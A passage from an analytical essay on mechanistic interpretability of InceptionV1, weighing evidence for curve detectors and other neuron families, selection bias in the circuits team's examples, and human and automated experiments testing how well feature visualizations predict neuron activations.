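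Neurons in the next layer, mixed4a, combine the outputs of the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, as expected if the curve detectors really detect curves. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) shows that the arrangement of weights that combines large curves into a large circle in mixed4a also combines small curves into a small circle in an earlier layer.

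One neuron in mixed4a, 4a:406, looks like another curve detector, except that it also responds at two other angles for no apparent reason. The photographs that activate it show cups and pans from an angle, so it makes more sense to describe it as detecting a tilted circle. The team cited this as an example of how subjective interpretability can be. It also shows that an unexplained secondary response can be a sign that the description is wrong.

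### How symmetry reduces the work

The curve circuit's roughly 50,000 weights were manageable because so many of them repeat. Olah and colleagues call the pattern equivariance, and define it with an equation:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is an image, f gives the activations of the ten curve detectors at some position, and g is a rotation by one step. Rotating the image and then computing the activations gives the same result as computing them and then moving each one to the next neuron. For example, if the original activations are 2, 5, 2 and seven zeros, rotating the image by one step gives 0, 2, 5, 2 and six zeros.

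The weights have the same symmetry. Suppose a family of ten early curve detectors connects to a family of ten later ones, which makes 100 grids of weights. If each grid depends only on the angle between its two detectors, there are 10 different patterns, and the other 90 grids are rotated copies. Mirror images reduce the number to 6, because a difference of 36 degrees clockwise is the reflection of 36 degrees counterclockwise. That is about 17 times fewer patterns than grids. Two families of 30 would have 900 grids and 16 patterns, about 56 times fewer. The factor of 50 that Olah gave 80,000 Hours for the whole circuit is therefore plausible if some of its families are large.

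The equivariance article acknowledges limits to this shortcut. Someone first has to find the families, which took the team quite a lot of work. The copies also aren't exact, and one neuron might have slightly different connections or a small exception that the others lack. To illustrate the article's circuit, the team chose four curve detectors because of their clean weights and even spacing.

Symmetry saves a lot of work in understanding the circuit but much less in checking it, because each copy still has to be examined for exceptions. A computer could do much of this by rotating one neuron's weights and comparing them with another's. But weights on a five-by-five grid can't be rotated exactly by 36 degrees, so some differences will always remain, and a person would have to decide which of them matter.

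The team also tested the idea on a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which they forced half of the neurons into sets of 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, but it learned curve detectors and several other families known from InceptionV1. They counted this as a successful prediction. It is mild evidence that the families are real and don't just reflect how people sorted the neurons.

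### Writing the neurons by hand

Olah asked in his slides how the team could know that it wasn't fooling itself, and the handwritten curve detectors were part of his answer. One researcher set their weights using only the team's understanding of the algorithm, without looking at the original weights. He had already studied the network closely, so the experiment tested whether the rules he had learned from it were precise enough to produce working weights.

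This is the most demanding of the seven tests. The match on drawn curves in *Curve Circuits* shows that the geometric part of the explanation is good enough to reproduce the neurons' main behavior.

The handwritten version is weak on colors and textures, probably because the researchers left out some connections. Connections from color contrast detectors to line detectors could matter here. A change of color across a line excites the line detector, whatever the colors are, and a change of color along the line inhibits it. This should help the network find the edge of a red object on a green background of the same brightness. Cammarata also found that, from layer to layer, the network's shape neurons use increasingly sophisticated neurons for texture and other surface properties.

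This omission is significant because much of the difficulty of detecting curves in photographs lies in ignoring color and texture. The researchers showed that the original neurons detect curves regardless of color and texture, but the algorithm they wrote down only partly reproduces this property.

Agreement on drawn curves also doesn't show how well the whole network would work with the handwritten neurons in place. When Olah told 80,000 Hours about splicing in handwritten parts, he gave no accuracy figure. A fair measure would be how much of the accuracy lost by removing the original neurons comes back when the handwritten ones replace them. If removing the originals lowered accuracy from 70% to 66%, and the replacements raised it to 69%, they would have restored three quarters of the loss. The handwritten neurons could do very well on drawings and still restore little of the lost accuracy,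 because photographs are full of color and texture.

### What the team could not explain

Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights that suggested a second cause of firing, but they didn't understand the role of many small weights, so they did not rule out other causes that are rare or weak. Weak responses can add up, however. They largely make up the 45% of expected value that came from images without a recognized curve, because strong responses nearly always came from curves. Olah later warned that, until researchers understand superposition, unknown behaviors could always appear suddenly, and this may be true even of the curve detectors.

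The neurons are also surprisingly fragile. In the experiments with drawn curves, barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The team found the same problem in other families, as early as the Gabor filters in the second layer. The drawn-curve experiments varied only those two properties, and the researchers suspected that changing individual pixels would reveal worse cases. Describing 3b:379 as a curve detector correctly predicts that it will fire for a certain curve, but not that a nearly identical curve can produce a much weaker response.

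Curve detectors also show an effect called combing: they respond more strongly if short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The team saw this in several networks, and other researchers found a hint of it in a neuron from a macaque's visual cortex. Combing might help the network recognize spoked wheels and clocks with marks around the rim, or it might help with fur. Perpendicular lines might also contrast more strongly with the curve. Or combing may have no use and be a side effect of how earlier layers implement inhibition. Unlike a rare secondary response, combing is easy to see in the neurons' feature visualizations. After months of study, the team still couldn't explain it and had no favorite among these possibilities.

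### A week that turned into months

The researchers expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. Olah had noticed the family and begun experimenting with it by mid-2018, and the article on its circuit came out in January 2021, though the team did a lot of other work in between. At first they worried that ten neurons were too narrow a subject for a paper, but they ended up planning three and thought a complete investigation would take a book.

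This seems discouraging for anyone who wants to explain the whole network, but the researchers replied that the basics of a neuron family are usually easy to understand. Microscope, an OpenAI website, displays a neuron's feature visualization and dataset examples within seconds, and the researchers said they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the first three kinds of evidence often convinced him, and then the researchers would present three more.

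The curve detectors support this reply, since months of work confirmed the first impression. But one family can't show how often first impressions are wrong. The first impression also covered only what the neurons mainly respond to, and nobody could have used it to write the weights by hand. It didn't include the neurons' sensitivity to tiny changes or how much of their output comes from images without an obvious curve.

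If one person takes three months to explain ten neurons as thoroughly as the curve detectors, explaining all 5,808 would take that person about 145 years. The thousand people whom Olah imagined auditing a network could do it in less than two months. Both estimates assume that the other neurons are no harder to explain and are as easy to group into families of rotated copies, but such copies become less common in the middle layers.

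## How the examples were chosen and what that does to the evidence

The team picked the curve detectors itself, so its success with them doesn't show how well the same methods would work on a neuron picked at random. The worry that the published cases make InceptionV1 look easier to understand than it is can be put as an argument:

1. The team chose its published cases partly because they were tractable.
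2. Neurons that are tractable to study tend to be simpler than the others, so researchers are more likely to find a good explanation for them.
3. Therefore, success on the published cases overstates how well the methods would do on the rest of the network.

The size of the bias depends on how much more likely researchers were to choose neurons they could explain. Suppose they can explain 30% of all neurons, and each of those is ten times as likely to appear in an article as any other neuron. Then explainable neurons make up (30 × 10) / (30 × 10 + 70 × 1) = 81% of the published ones. If researchers publish articles only about neurons they can explain, the share is 100% whatever the true rate is.

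The way the examples were chosen could undermine the claim in *Zoom In* that the typical neuron is understandable. It doesn't affect claims that something exists, because one good example is enough to show that InceptionV1 contains a curve detector.

### Why the team started where it did

The researchers were open about why they chose their examples. They called early vision particularly easy to study because it is "close to the input, the circuits are only a few layers deep", and there aren't many different neurons. They chose curves partly because these are "simple to generate" and close to the edge detectors that skeptics already accepted. Olah and colleagues similarly justified studying circuits at all by saying that it is very hard to make reliable statements about a whole network, but a tiny part of one can be investigated rigorously. They called their examples illustrative, and didn't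 find it surprising that people can understand something as intuitive as a curve detector.

So the team chose its cases partly for tractability, but it had other reasons too. To persuade skeptics, it needed a feature that some of them doubted, which ruled out the easiest cases. The dog head circuit also spans four layers and lies well beyond early vision. But a synthetic test of a dog head detector requires a 3D model of a dog, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that several of their tests take a lot of effort for such abstract features. They planned a later article analyzing the dog circuit in depth, but none of the thread's nine articles does so. That may only be because Olah left OpenAI. Still, the features that did get full articles of their own are all in early vision.

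### Are tractable neurons simpler?

The second premise is harder to judge, because a neuron can be tractable in several ways. Curves are easy to draw, which makes a description of a curve neuron easier to test but no more likely to be right. A neuron in mixed4b could detect dog heads just as cleanly as 3b:379 detects curves, but the evidence would take more work to gather.

A neuron's depth matters more, at least for anyone who wants to trace it back to the pixels. If 95% of what a researcher believes carries over from each layer to the next, 77% is left after five layers and 54% after all twelve. But the team didn't always have to trace neurons back this way, because feature visualization and dataset examples work directly on a neuron at any depth.

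Features close to the input aren't always simple either. The edge and color detectors in conv2d0, the first layer, are messier than those in other networks. The team guessed that the training signal had reached the earliest layers poorly, because InceptionV1 predates techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

The coverage rates fit the premise. Olah put coverage at about 80% in early vision, and his totals imply a much lower rate in later layers. Applying the early rate to all 5,808 neurons would give about 4,650 understood neurons, over 50% more than the 3,000 the team reported.

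The lower rate in the later layers is the product of two numbers, the share of neurons that somebody seriously studied and the share of those that turned out to be explainable, so it doesn't measure how difficult those layers are. A rate of 45% could mean that the team studied half of the later neurons and explained 90% of those, or that it studied 90% and explained half. More work might raise the total to 90% in the first case but would barely get it past 50% in the second. Olah gave neither number. Even 90% could be too optimistic, because researchers who are free to choose will probably start with the neurons that look promising and leave the harder ones for later.

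*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) directly compared neurons hand-picked for interpretability with random ones. Participants predicted which of two photographs would strongly activate an InceptionV1 neuron, and they did only slightly better on the hand-picked neurons, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is evidence against a large selection effect, but the experiment had ten participants, the hand-picked neurons all came from a single type of branch, and the photographs all activated the neuron either extremely strongly or extremely weakly. Picking the right photograph is also a much lower standard than the one the curve detectors met.

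### A feature that nobody expected

The program's best answer to the concern about selection is a family of neurons that the team hadn't thought to look for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of the 256 neurons in mixed3a, which respond to fine detail (high frequency) on one side and smoothness (low frequency) on the other. The team came across them while systematically going through the early layers, and was confused by them at first. The article raises a version of the selection concern, that researchers might be able to understand only highly intuitive features, and offers these neurons as a counterexample.

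The photographs that activate these neurons often show something sharp against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. The neurons also fire where detail changes within a single object, for example between the brushed metal of a music player and its shiny screen, so they don't only detect boundaries between objects. In synthetic images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, each neuron responded mainly to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

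The team then used the weights to decide between two accounts of how the neurons get their orientation. They might inherit it from earlier neurons that already detect a change of texture in one direction. Or they might combine earlier neurons that have no preferred direction, with one kind on the left and another on the right. To find out, the researchers approximated the weight from each earlier neuron c at each grid position p as a sum of two terms:

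W(c, p) ≈ h(c) · H(p) + l(c) · L(p)

Here h(c) and l(c) are never negative and give how much neuron c belongs to each of two groups. H(p) and L(p) can be positive or negative and give each group's effect at position p. One group responded to fine textures and the other to smooth ones, both largely regardless of orientation, and the same two groups fed every detector. These findings support the second account.

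To see why the arrangement works, suppose a simplified detector gives the fine group a weight of +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the smooth group the reverse. With feathers on the left and blur on the right, the fine group might have an activation of 2 on the left and the smooth group 2 on the right, for a total of 4. If feathers fill the whole image, the fine group has an activation of 2 on both sides, and the total is 2 − 2 = 0. The detector therefore responds to a change in texture rather than to the texture itself.

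The article also reports a connection the team didn't expect. Neuron 181 of conv2d2 already detects a contrast between textures, so its weights to one of the detectors should have formed a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, it contributed much like an ordinary detector of fine texture. The authors warn that a bottleneck between the two layers may have made the two groups look cleaner, though they found similar groups in other networks without it.

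More support came from neuroscience. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in mice viewing photographs and trained a model to predict the responses. They used the model to design varied images that should excite each neuron, then confirmed in the same mice that they did. Many neurons divided their part of the visual field in two, with one side responding to any crop of a preferred texture and the other to a fixed pattern. Among 1,200 randomly selected neurons, 77% preferred finer detail on the texture side and about 5% preferred the opposite. Ding and colleagues note that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks.

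In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a feature first in an artificial network and then in a brain would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and some neuroscientists suggested this feature to them as a candidate. The mouse experiment wasn't designed to test that suggestion, so its result is somewhat weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. The result still makes it much less likely that the team imagined a pattern in the images.

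This shows that a feature can be unexpected and still understandable. But high-low frequency detectors have nearly every other advantage of curve detectors. They are in early vision, they come in rotated copies, and a short program can draw the images needed to test them. The team also wrote the article about them after they had turned out to be simple. Nobody reported how many other puzzling neurons the team had studied for as long without success.

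### A full catalog, open weights and long experience

The catalog of early vision partly addresses the concern about cherry-picking because it covers every neuron in the first five layers, including those that are hard to interpret. It doesn't cover later layers, though. The researchers also decided how long to study each neuron and what to call it, so the descriptions are still subject to bias.

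The team also offered its diagrams of each early neuron's 50 strongest connections as an unbiased view for people concerned about cherry-picking. The diagrams prevent an author from showing only the connections that support an explanation. They are less useful for judging the explanation as a whole, because they omit the weaker connections and show the rest through the team's own feature visualizations.

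Only one of the program's replies concerns neurons in general. After thousands of hours of study, the researchers believed that the typical neuron is understandable, and that even neurons that seem mysterious at first usually have a simple explanation. Their judgment deserves weight, because people who have spent that long with a network know far more about it than their articles contain. But they didn't publish a record of which neurons they had tried to understand and how each attempt ended. By Olah's total, they understood a minority of the neurons, so their claim about the typical neuron was partly a forecast about neurons they didn't yet understand.

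### Intuition as evidence

Long experience can also make people confident in a mistake. Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition, and they included the work of Olah's team among their examples. They warned that a striking picture gives people a feeling of comprehension whether or not it is accurate, and that inspecting pictures invites cherry-picking, even unintentionally. In their view, pictures of single neurons encourage three assumptions that researchers too rarely check:

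- The picture represents how the neuron behaves.
- The neuron is responsible for a distinct part of what the network does.
- The neuron is representative of the network.

The circuits team cites saliency maps as a warning. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. Other researchers replaced all of a network's weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map. The maps looked right because they emphasized edges, which people also find important. Being misled by a picture that looks right is less likely with the curve detectors than with most of the 3,000 neurons, because the team checked the curve detectors' pictures against drawn curves and against the weights.

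Morcos and Leavitt also cited experiments on class selectivity, which measures how much a neuron's response differs between output categories. In one, they trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity and found that the networks largely didn't need it, and sometimes performed better without it. This is weaker evidence against the circuits program than it seems. A curve detector responds to clocks, cups and wheels, so it may have low class selectivity even though it detects a specific feature.

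Their remedies are to state hypotheses that could turn out false, to be more suspicious of a picture the more convincing it feels, to measure things, and to test whether explanations help people. To illustrate the first, they call "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" a very weak hypothesis, because nobody can say what would refute it. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but still weak. A strong version predicts that removing curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on directions across several neurons, in which case removing such a direction should lower accuracy more.

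*Zoom In*'s claim that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks" is close to the weak end of that series. Much of the work on particular neurons is much stronger, and Olah and colleagues wrote that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Morcos and Leavitt also accept that an existence proof can be informative if there were strong reasons to doubt the thing existed. Many researchers did doubt that meaningful neurons exist beyond the first layer, so the curve detectors should have changed some minds.

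One reader who discussed *Zoom In* online raised a related objection using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Anyone can predict what a single cell will do next, but there is no obvious shortcut for predicting its state a million steps ahead. Understanding every small part might therefore not help us understand the behavior of the whole. Others replied that a trained network differs from a random grid because it has learned from a world full of repeated structures such as trees and cars. That's a good reason to expect some large-scale order in InceptionV1, but that order might not be made of parts that people can name.

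Another commenter doubted that the picture would hold for very deep networks with residual connections, where each layer makes a small adjustment to a running total. The high-low frequency detectors are a partial answer, because the team also found them in ResNetV2-50, which has such connections, at about the same depth as in InceptionV1. A third worried that researchers might learn to tell stories about 95% of the weights and miss something important in the other 5%. This is also a selection problem, because the weights still unexplained after years of work aren't a random sample, so nobody can assume that they resemble the explained ones.

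Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the choice to explain neurons also needs testing. Neuroscientists once hoped that face-selective cells would explain how the brain recognizes faces, but later found that much of the information is spread over many cells. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still read out what an animal's task involved after excluding the individually selective neurons. Hu and colleagues think that research on image classifiers repeated this history. They warn against treating an interpretable unit as a mechanism before showing that the network uses it, what it contributes and how it works with other parts.

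The curve circuit does fairly well by this standard, since its weights show how the detectors work and which later neurons use them. But Hu and colleagues' advice to check neighboring levels of description suggests removing the ten neurons and testing how well the rest of mixed3b still encodes curves. The seven arguments for curve detectors don't include this test. If the rest of the layer encodes curves almost as well, the ten neurons are real curve detectors but only part of how the network represents curves.

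### What a fair sample would need

To find out how much of InceptionV1 people can understand, researchers would have to choose neurons at random. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen neurons turned out to be understandable, the true share would probably be between 50% and 70%. Two such samples, one from early vision and one from the later layers, would allow a fair comparison between them. At the team's rate of about an hour per neuron, each sample would take about 100 hours, a small fraction of the time the team had already spent. Studying 100 neurons as thoroughly as the curve detectors would take one person about two and a half years.

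Each neuron should get the same amount of time, fixed in advance, and count as unexplained if the time runs out. Spending ten times as long on the unexplained neurons would then show how many had only needed more effort. This would separate the two numbers that Olah's coverage figures combine.

The researchers would also have to use their description of a neuron to predict its response to new photographs, including many that activate it weakly, and write down those predictions before seeing the results. They should then check how accurately the description of another neuron in the same layer predicts the same responses, because a vague description such as "some kind of texture" can seem to work for almost anything.

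Random neurons aren't random features, however. If superposition is common in the network, researchers would also need a separate sample of directions.

Finally, the researchers would have to publish the failures along with the successes. For each failure, they would have to record whether the neuron responded to several unrelated things, had no description they could find, or had a description that predicted its behavior badly. The early vision catalog partly does this by identifying which neurons were hard to describe. The circuits thread has no comparable list for the later layers, where most of the unexplained neurons are.

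## Experiments on whether neuron descriptions predict activations

In 2020, the year the circuits thread opened, a research group in Tübingen, Germany, began testing people on random neurons of InceptionV1. The participants had to predict which photographs activate a neuron, and they did well as long as the photographs were extreme cases. They were shown the kinds of pictures from which the circuits team had made its descriptions, but never a description such as "curve detector", so the experiments test the evidence behind the descriptions and not the descriptions.

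### Matching photographs to neurons

In each trial of the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, a participant saw two photographs, one from the top of a neuron's activation range and one from the bottom. Beside them were nine reference images that activate the neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant had to pick the photograph that belonged with the strong references, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

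Ten people who knew about convolutional networks did this for 45 neurons. The researchers had drawn 36 of the neurons at random, one from each branch of each of the nine blocks, and picked the other nine because they were easy to interpret. The participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations as references, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% without any references.

If people either know the answer or guess, their accuracy can be used to estimate how often they knew. Knowing a share k of the answers gives an accuracy of k + (1 − k)/2, so 92% accuracy means they knew 84% of the answers, and 82% accuracy means they knew 64%. These are shares of trials, so they don't imply that people understood 84% of the neurons.

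The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that the photographs worked better. Part of the advantage may come from resemblance, since photographs of dogs look alike whichever part of the image the neuron responds to. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation of a neuron should help with natural images, since those are what the network has to classify. That's fair, but it doesn't show that people learned more from the photographs about what caused the activation.

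A second experiment used 80 random neurons and 23 people, 13 of whom had no expertise. With nine strong and nine weak references, participants scored 91% with photographs and 72% with feature visualizations. With a single strong reference, the scores fell to 73% and 64%, so articles that show one picture per neuron may not give readers enough to predict its activations. The experts did no better than the others. If experience makes no difference to the score, the task can't measure the kind of understanding that the circuits team spent thousands of hours acquiring.

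Some neurons were much harder than others. In the first experiment, only four of ten people answered correctly for the neuron that was hardest with feature visualizations, and only four of ten for the one that was hardest with photographs. For each of these neurons, nine of ten people answered correctly when they saw the other kind of picture, which supports the circuits team's practice of using both. The researchers also admitted that they were often surprised by participants' correct choices and couldn't see how participants had made them.

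People can pass this test even when a neuron is polysemantic. The strong references for 4e:55, for example, might include five cats and four car fronts, and anyone who sees a photograph of a car front will choose correctly. A score of 92% is therefore compatible with a network full of polysemantic neurons. The score does show that the photographs activating a random neuron most strongly usually have something visible in common, which is encouraging for the circuits program because it started from such pictures.

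### Covering part of a photograph

Someone who knows what makes a neuron fire should be able to predict how covering part of an image changes the neuron's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, using 18 random InceptionV1 neurons, two from each block. They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about 16% of the image. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. People had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more.

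Fifty online participants took part in each of five conditions, which differed in the reference images shown. People who saw feature visualizations were right 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot scored 66% to 67%. People who saw no reference images scored 60%, so the images added only about seven percentage points.

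Simple rules that used no information about the neuron did nearly as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch of pixels. When the researchers combined three people's judgments about the main object by majority vote, the first rule reached 70%, slightly more than participants managed with feature visualizations, although pooling three people's judgments gave the rule an advantage.

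This result counts against the claim that feature visualizations isolate what causes a neuron to fire. But the square was crude, often covering an eye and much of the face around it. People also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, so in some trials they probably had to judge very small differences. And they spent only about four to nine seconds on each trial, while the circuits team spent about an hour on each neuron it felt it understood. The result is more worrying for the many neurons in the early vision catalog that the team studied for only a few minutes.

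### GoogLeNet beside newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the matching task on GoogLeNet and eight other networks. The largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million weights, about 13 times as many as GoogLeNet, and some of the others were trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. The researchers tested 84 random neurons per network and collected answers from 30 people for each neuron.

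With photographs as references, every network scored about 80%, and none of the newer ones was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The two most modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower. Feature visualizations were again less helpful than photographs for every network the researchers tried them on.

The table summarizes the human experiments, in all of which guessing gives 50%.

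| Task | Neurons | Participants | With feature visualizations | With photographs | With no references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, first experiment (Borowski and colleagues) | 45, of which 36 random | 10 | 82% | 92% | About 50% |
| Matching, second experiment (Borowski and colleagues) | 80 random | 23 | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| Covered photographs, 2021 (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 18 random | 50 per condition | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |
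| Matching in nine networks, 2023 (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 84 random per network | 63 per network and condition | Lower than with photographs | About 80% | Not tested |

The 2023 sample was random but didn't give every neuron the same chance of being chosen. The researchers first drew a layer and then a neuron within it, so the 256 neurons of mixed3a were together as likely to be sampled as the 1,024 of mixed5b. The score therefore describes an average layer better than an average neuron. For GoogLeNet, they drew only from the outputs of the nine blocks, which left out the three opening layers and the bottlenecks.

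They estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Instead of paying people to do this, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, wrote a program that does the matching task. It uses an existing model that estimates how similar two images look to a person. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph q and a set of reference images E. With a strong photograph q⁺, a weak one q⁻, and the reference sets E⁺ and E⁻, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

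p = σ(α · [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant that the researchers set using a small part of the human data. Suppose the strong photograph has similarities of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the weak photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The term in brackets is then (0.6 − 0.3) − (0.35 − 0.45) = 0.4. If α were 5, the probability would be σ(2), or 88%. A neuron's score is the average over 20 such trials.

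The program's scores for individual neurons had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. A perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82, because each human score came from about 30 answers. The researchers then used the program to find the 42 easiest and 42 hardest GoogLeNet neurons among those nobody had tested. Its average scores for the two groups were 0.99 and 0.63, and new participants' averages were close to these. This is good evidence that the program can replace people in this task.

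The researchers applied the measure to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. By this measure, the circuits team had therefore worked on an unusually favorable network, although the range is narrow. Networks that classify photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores.

A high score shows that the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly look similar, but it doesn't show that the neuron does anything useful for classification. In the same paper, the researchers tracked the score of one network, a ResNet-50, through its training. It scored above chance before training, when its weights were random. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then fell while the network became better at classifying. Many of the untrained neurons seemed to respond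 to color, and photographs of the same color look alike.

### The middle of a neuron's range

The high scores in the matching task come from photographs at the two ends of each neuron's activation range. For each neuron in the first experiment, Borowski and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by activation and used about 110 from each end, together about 0.4% of the total. A description can work perfectly on these photographs and still fail on nearly all the others.

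Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for dog heads, 2 for any other fur and 0 otherwise, and that 1% of photographs show a dog head and 20% show other fur. Someone using the description "dog head" can always tell which of two photographs activates the neuron more when one comes from the top of its range and the other from the bottom. But in about 94% of random pairs with different activations, one photograph shows other fur and the other shows neither fur nor a dog head, so the description doesn't help. Overall accuracy on these random pairs would be 53%, barely better than guessing. Other fur also supplies 80% of the neuron's total output (0.2 × 2 = 0.4, against 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for dog heads).

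Real neurons can have the same problem. Cammarata labeled photographs from across the activation range of neuron 3b:379 and found few curves in those that activated it weakly.

The task was also easier because Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the ReLU, so their weakest photographs were those with the most negative totals. For a curve detector, these would probably show curves facing the opposite way, which look very different from the curves that excite it. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so later layers don't receive this contrast. They often depend instead on the difference between a weak response and none.

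In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested a harder version of the task on neurons in two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the reference images but chose two photographs with less extreme activations, first taking the more strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile. Although this photograph still activated the neuron more than 99% of the others did, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and was close to 50% with feature visualizations. Accuracy fell further at the 95th percentile. Neurons that were easy in the original task were not always easy in the harder one.

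The researchers argued that the harder task was fair because the activations formed a single smooth hump, with no separate peak for the strongest images. They took this to mean that a neuron probably responds to the same thing throughout its range. That inference would be weak even for the dog head neuron above if its responses varied a little, because many slightly different causes can add up to a smooth distribution.

 

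The harder test didn't include GoogLeNet, so it doesn't show how far GoogLeNet's score would fall. Ranking first in the easy version is only weak evidence that its score would drop little, because a neuron's easy score was a poor predictor of the size of its drop. The references also all came from the extremes of activation, whereas the circuits team could look at dataset examples from every level. Those examples should help with the middle of the range, but Olah didn't say how many of the 3,000 neurons the team had studied this way.

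Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a way to choose images without a sharp cutoff. They argue that a set of top photographs depends too much on where the cutoff lies, and that optimized images can stray too far from natural ones. Their alternative is to give each natural image x a weight that grows with its activation s(x):

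q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here p(x) is how common the image is, q(x) is how often it should appear in the explanation, and β sets how strongly to favor high activations. Take 1,000 photographs, of which 900 have an activation of 0, 90 have 1 and 10 have 4. A cutoff at 3 would show only the last 10. With β = 1, those 10 would make up 32% of the explanation and the 90 weaker ones 14%, so a viewer would see both. Zhou and colleagues generate the images with a diffusion model that they steer toward higher activations. They tested the method on a newer vision model, DINOv3, so there is no score for InceptionV1, but the method does address the problem of explanations that leave out weaker activations.

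### Whether feature visualizations show normal behavior

Borowski and colleagues found that feature visualizations almost always activate a neuron about ten times as strongly as the photographs that activate it most. When the researchers stopped the optimization at the level of those photographs, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful. The snouts and curves that people recognize therefore appear only at activations that natural images don't reach.

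Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked whether the network handles these images the way it handles photographs. If a neuron near the output responds to cats, a good visualization of it should activate roughly the same neurons along the way as real cats do. For each layer, they compared three things:

- how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same category
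- how similar they are for photographs of different categories
- how similar the activations for a visualization are to those for photographs of the category it should represent

The first comparison gives the highest similarity a visualization could be expected to reach. The researchers found that visualizations and natural images largely take different paths through the network, and concluded that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show almost anything while barely changing how it classifies photographs.

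The conclusion seems too strong for early vision. A visualization of a neuron in mixed3b passes through only a few layers, so there are fewer unusual paths it could take, and the team confirmed the curve detectors' visualizations with drawn curves and real photographs. The team had fewer independent checks for neurons in the later layers, so the finding is a good reason to doubt descriptions of those neurons that rest mainly on visualizations. Hu and colleagues cite the finding as an example of how much a claim about a mechanism can depend on how it is measured.

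Geirhos and colleagues also proved that feature visualization can be reliable only for a very small set of functions, and never for a network we know nothing else about. They call a method unreliable if two neurons that behave differently can have the same visualization. Suppose one neuron outputs the strength of a curve, from 0 to 10. Another outputs either that number or 0.3 times the strength of any fur, also scored from 0 to 10, whichever is larger. A perfect curve gives both neurons their maximum of 10, so optimization could produce the same image for both, even though the second neuron also fires, at up to 3, for every furry animal.

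The weights could reveal the difference, because the second neuron needs an input that carries information about fur. The proof is therefore less of a problem for the curve detectors, whose weights the team read, than for neurons the team described from pictures alone. The proof also concerns worst-case guarantees and doesn't show how often visualizations of a trained network actually mislead people. Geirhos and colleagues still consider the visualizations useful.

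### Early and late layers

Olah's figures imply much lower coverage in the later layers than in early vision, but performance on the matching task shows no such decline. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, only the first and last of the nine blocks, mixed3a and mixed5b, seemed slightly harder. The researchers had expected feature visualizations to work better in lower layers, but did not find this. With only ten answers per neuron for each kind of reference, these comparisons could easily miss a moderate difference.

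The larger studies don't show an overall decline with depth either. In the 2023 study, a layer's position was only weakly related to its score in most of the nine networks. Across the 835 networks in the automated study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the layers, then rose steadily before dropping again in the last tenth. Overall, deeper layers scored higher. This pattern is an average over many designs, and InceptionV1 may not follow it.

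One explanation for the flat scores is that the later neurons of InceptionV1 are about as easy to characterize as the early ones, and the circuits team just hadn't reached most of them. Another is that the test gets easier in later layers for reasons unrelated to how well the neurons are understood. Photographs that activate a late neuron often show the same kind of object, which anyone can match. The tests also average a neuron's activation over all its positions, 784 in mixed3b but only 49 in mixed5b. A single clear curve has little effect on an average over 784 positions, so the strongest photographs for an early neuron may be those in which a pattern fills the frame. Both effects probably contribute, so the flat scores are only weak evidence that the team covered less of the later layers because it hadn't reached them yet.

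### Scoring written descriptions

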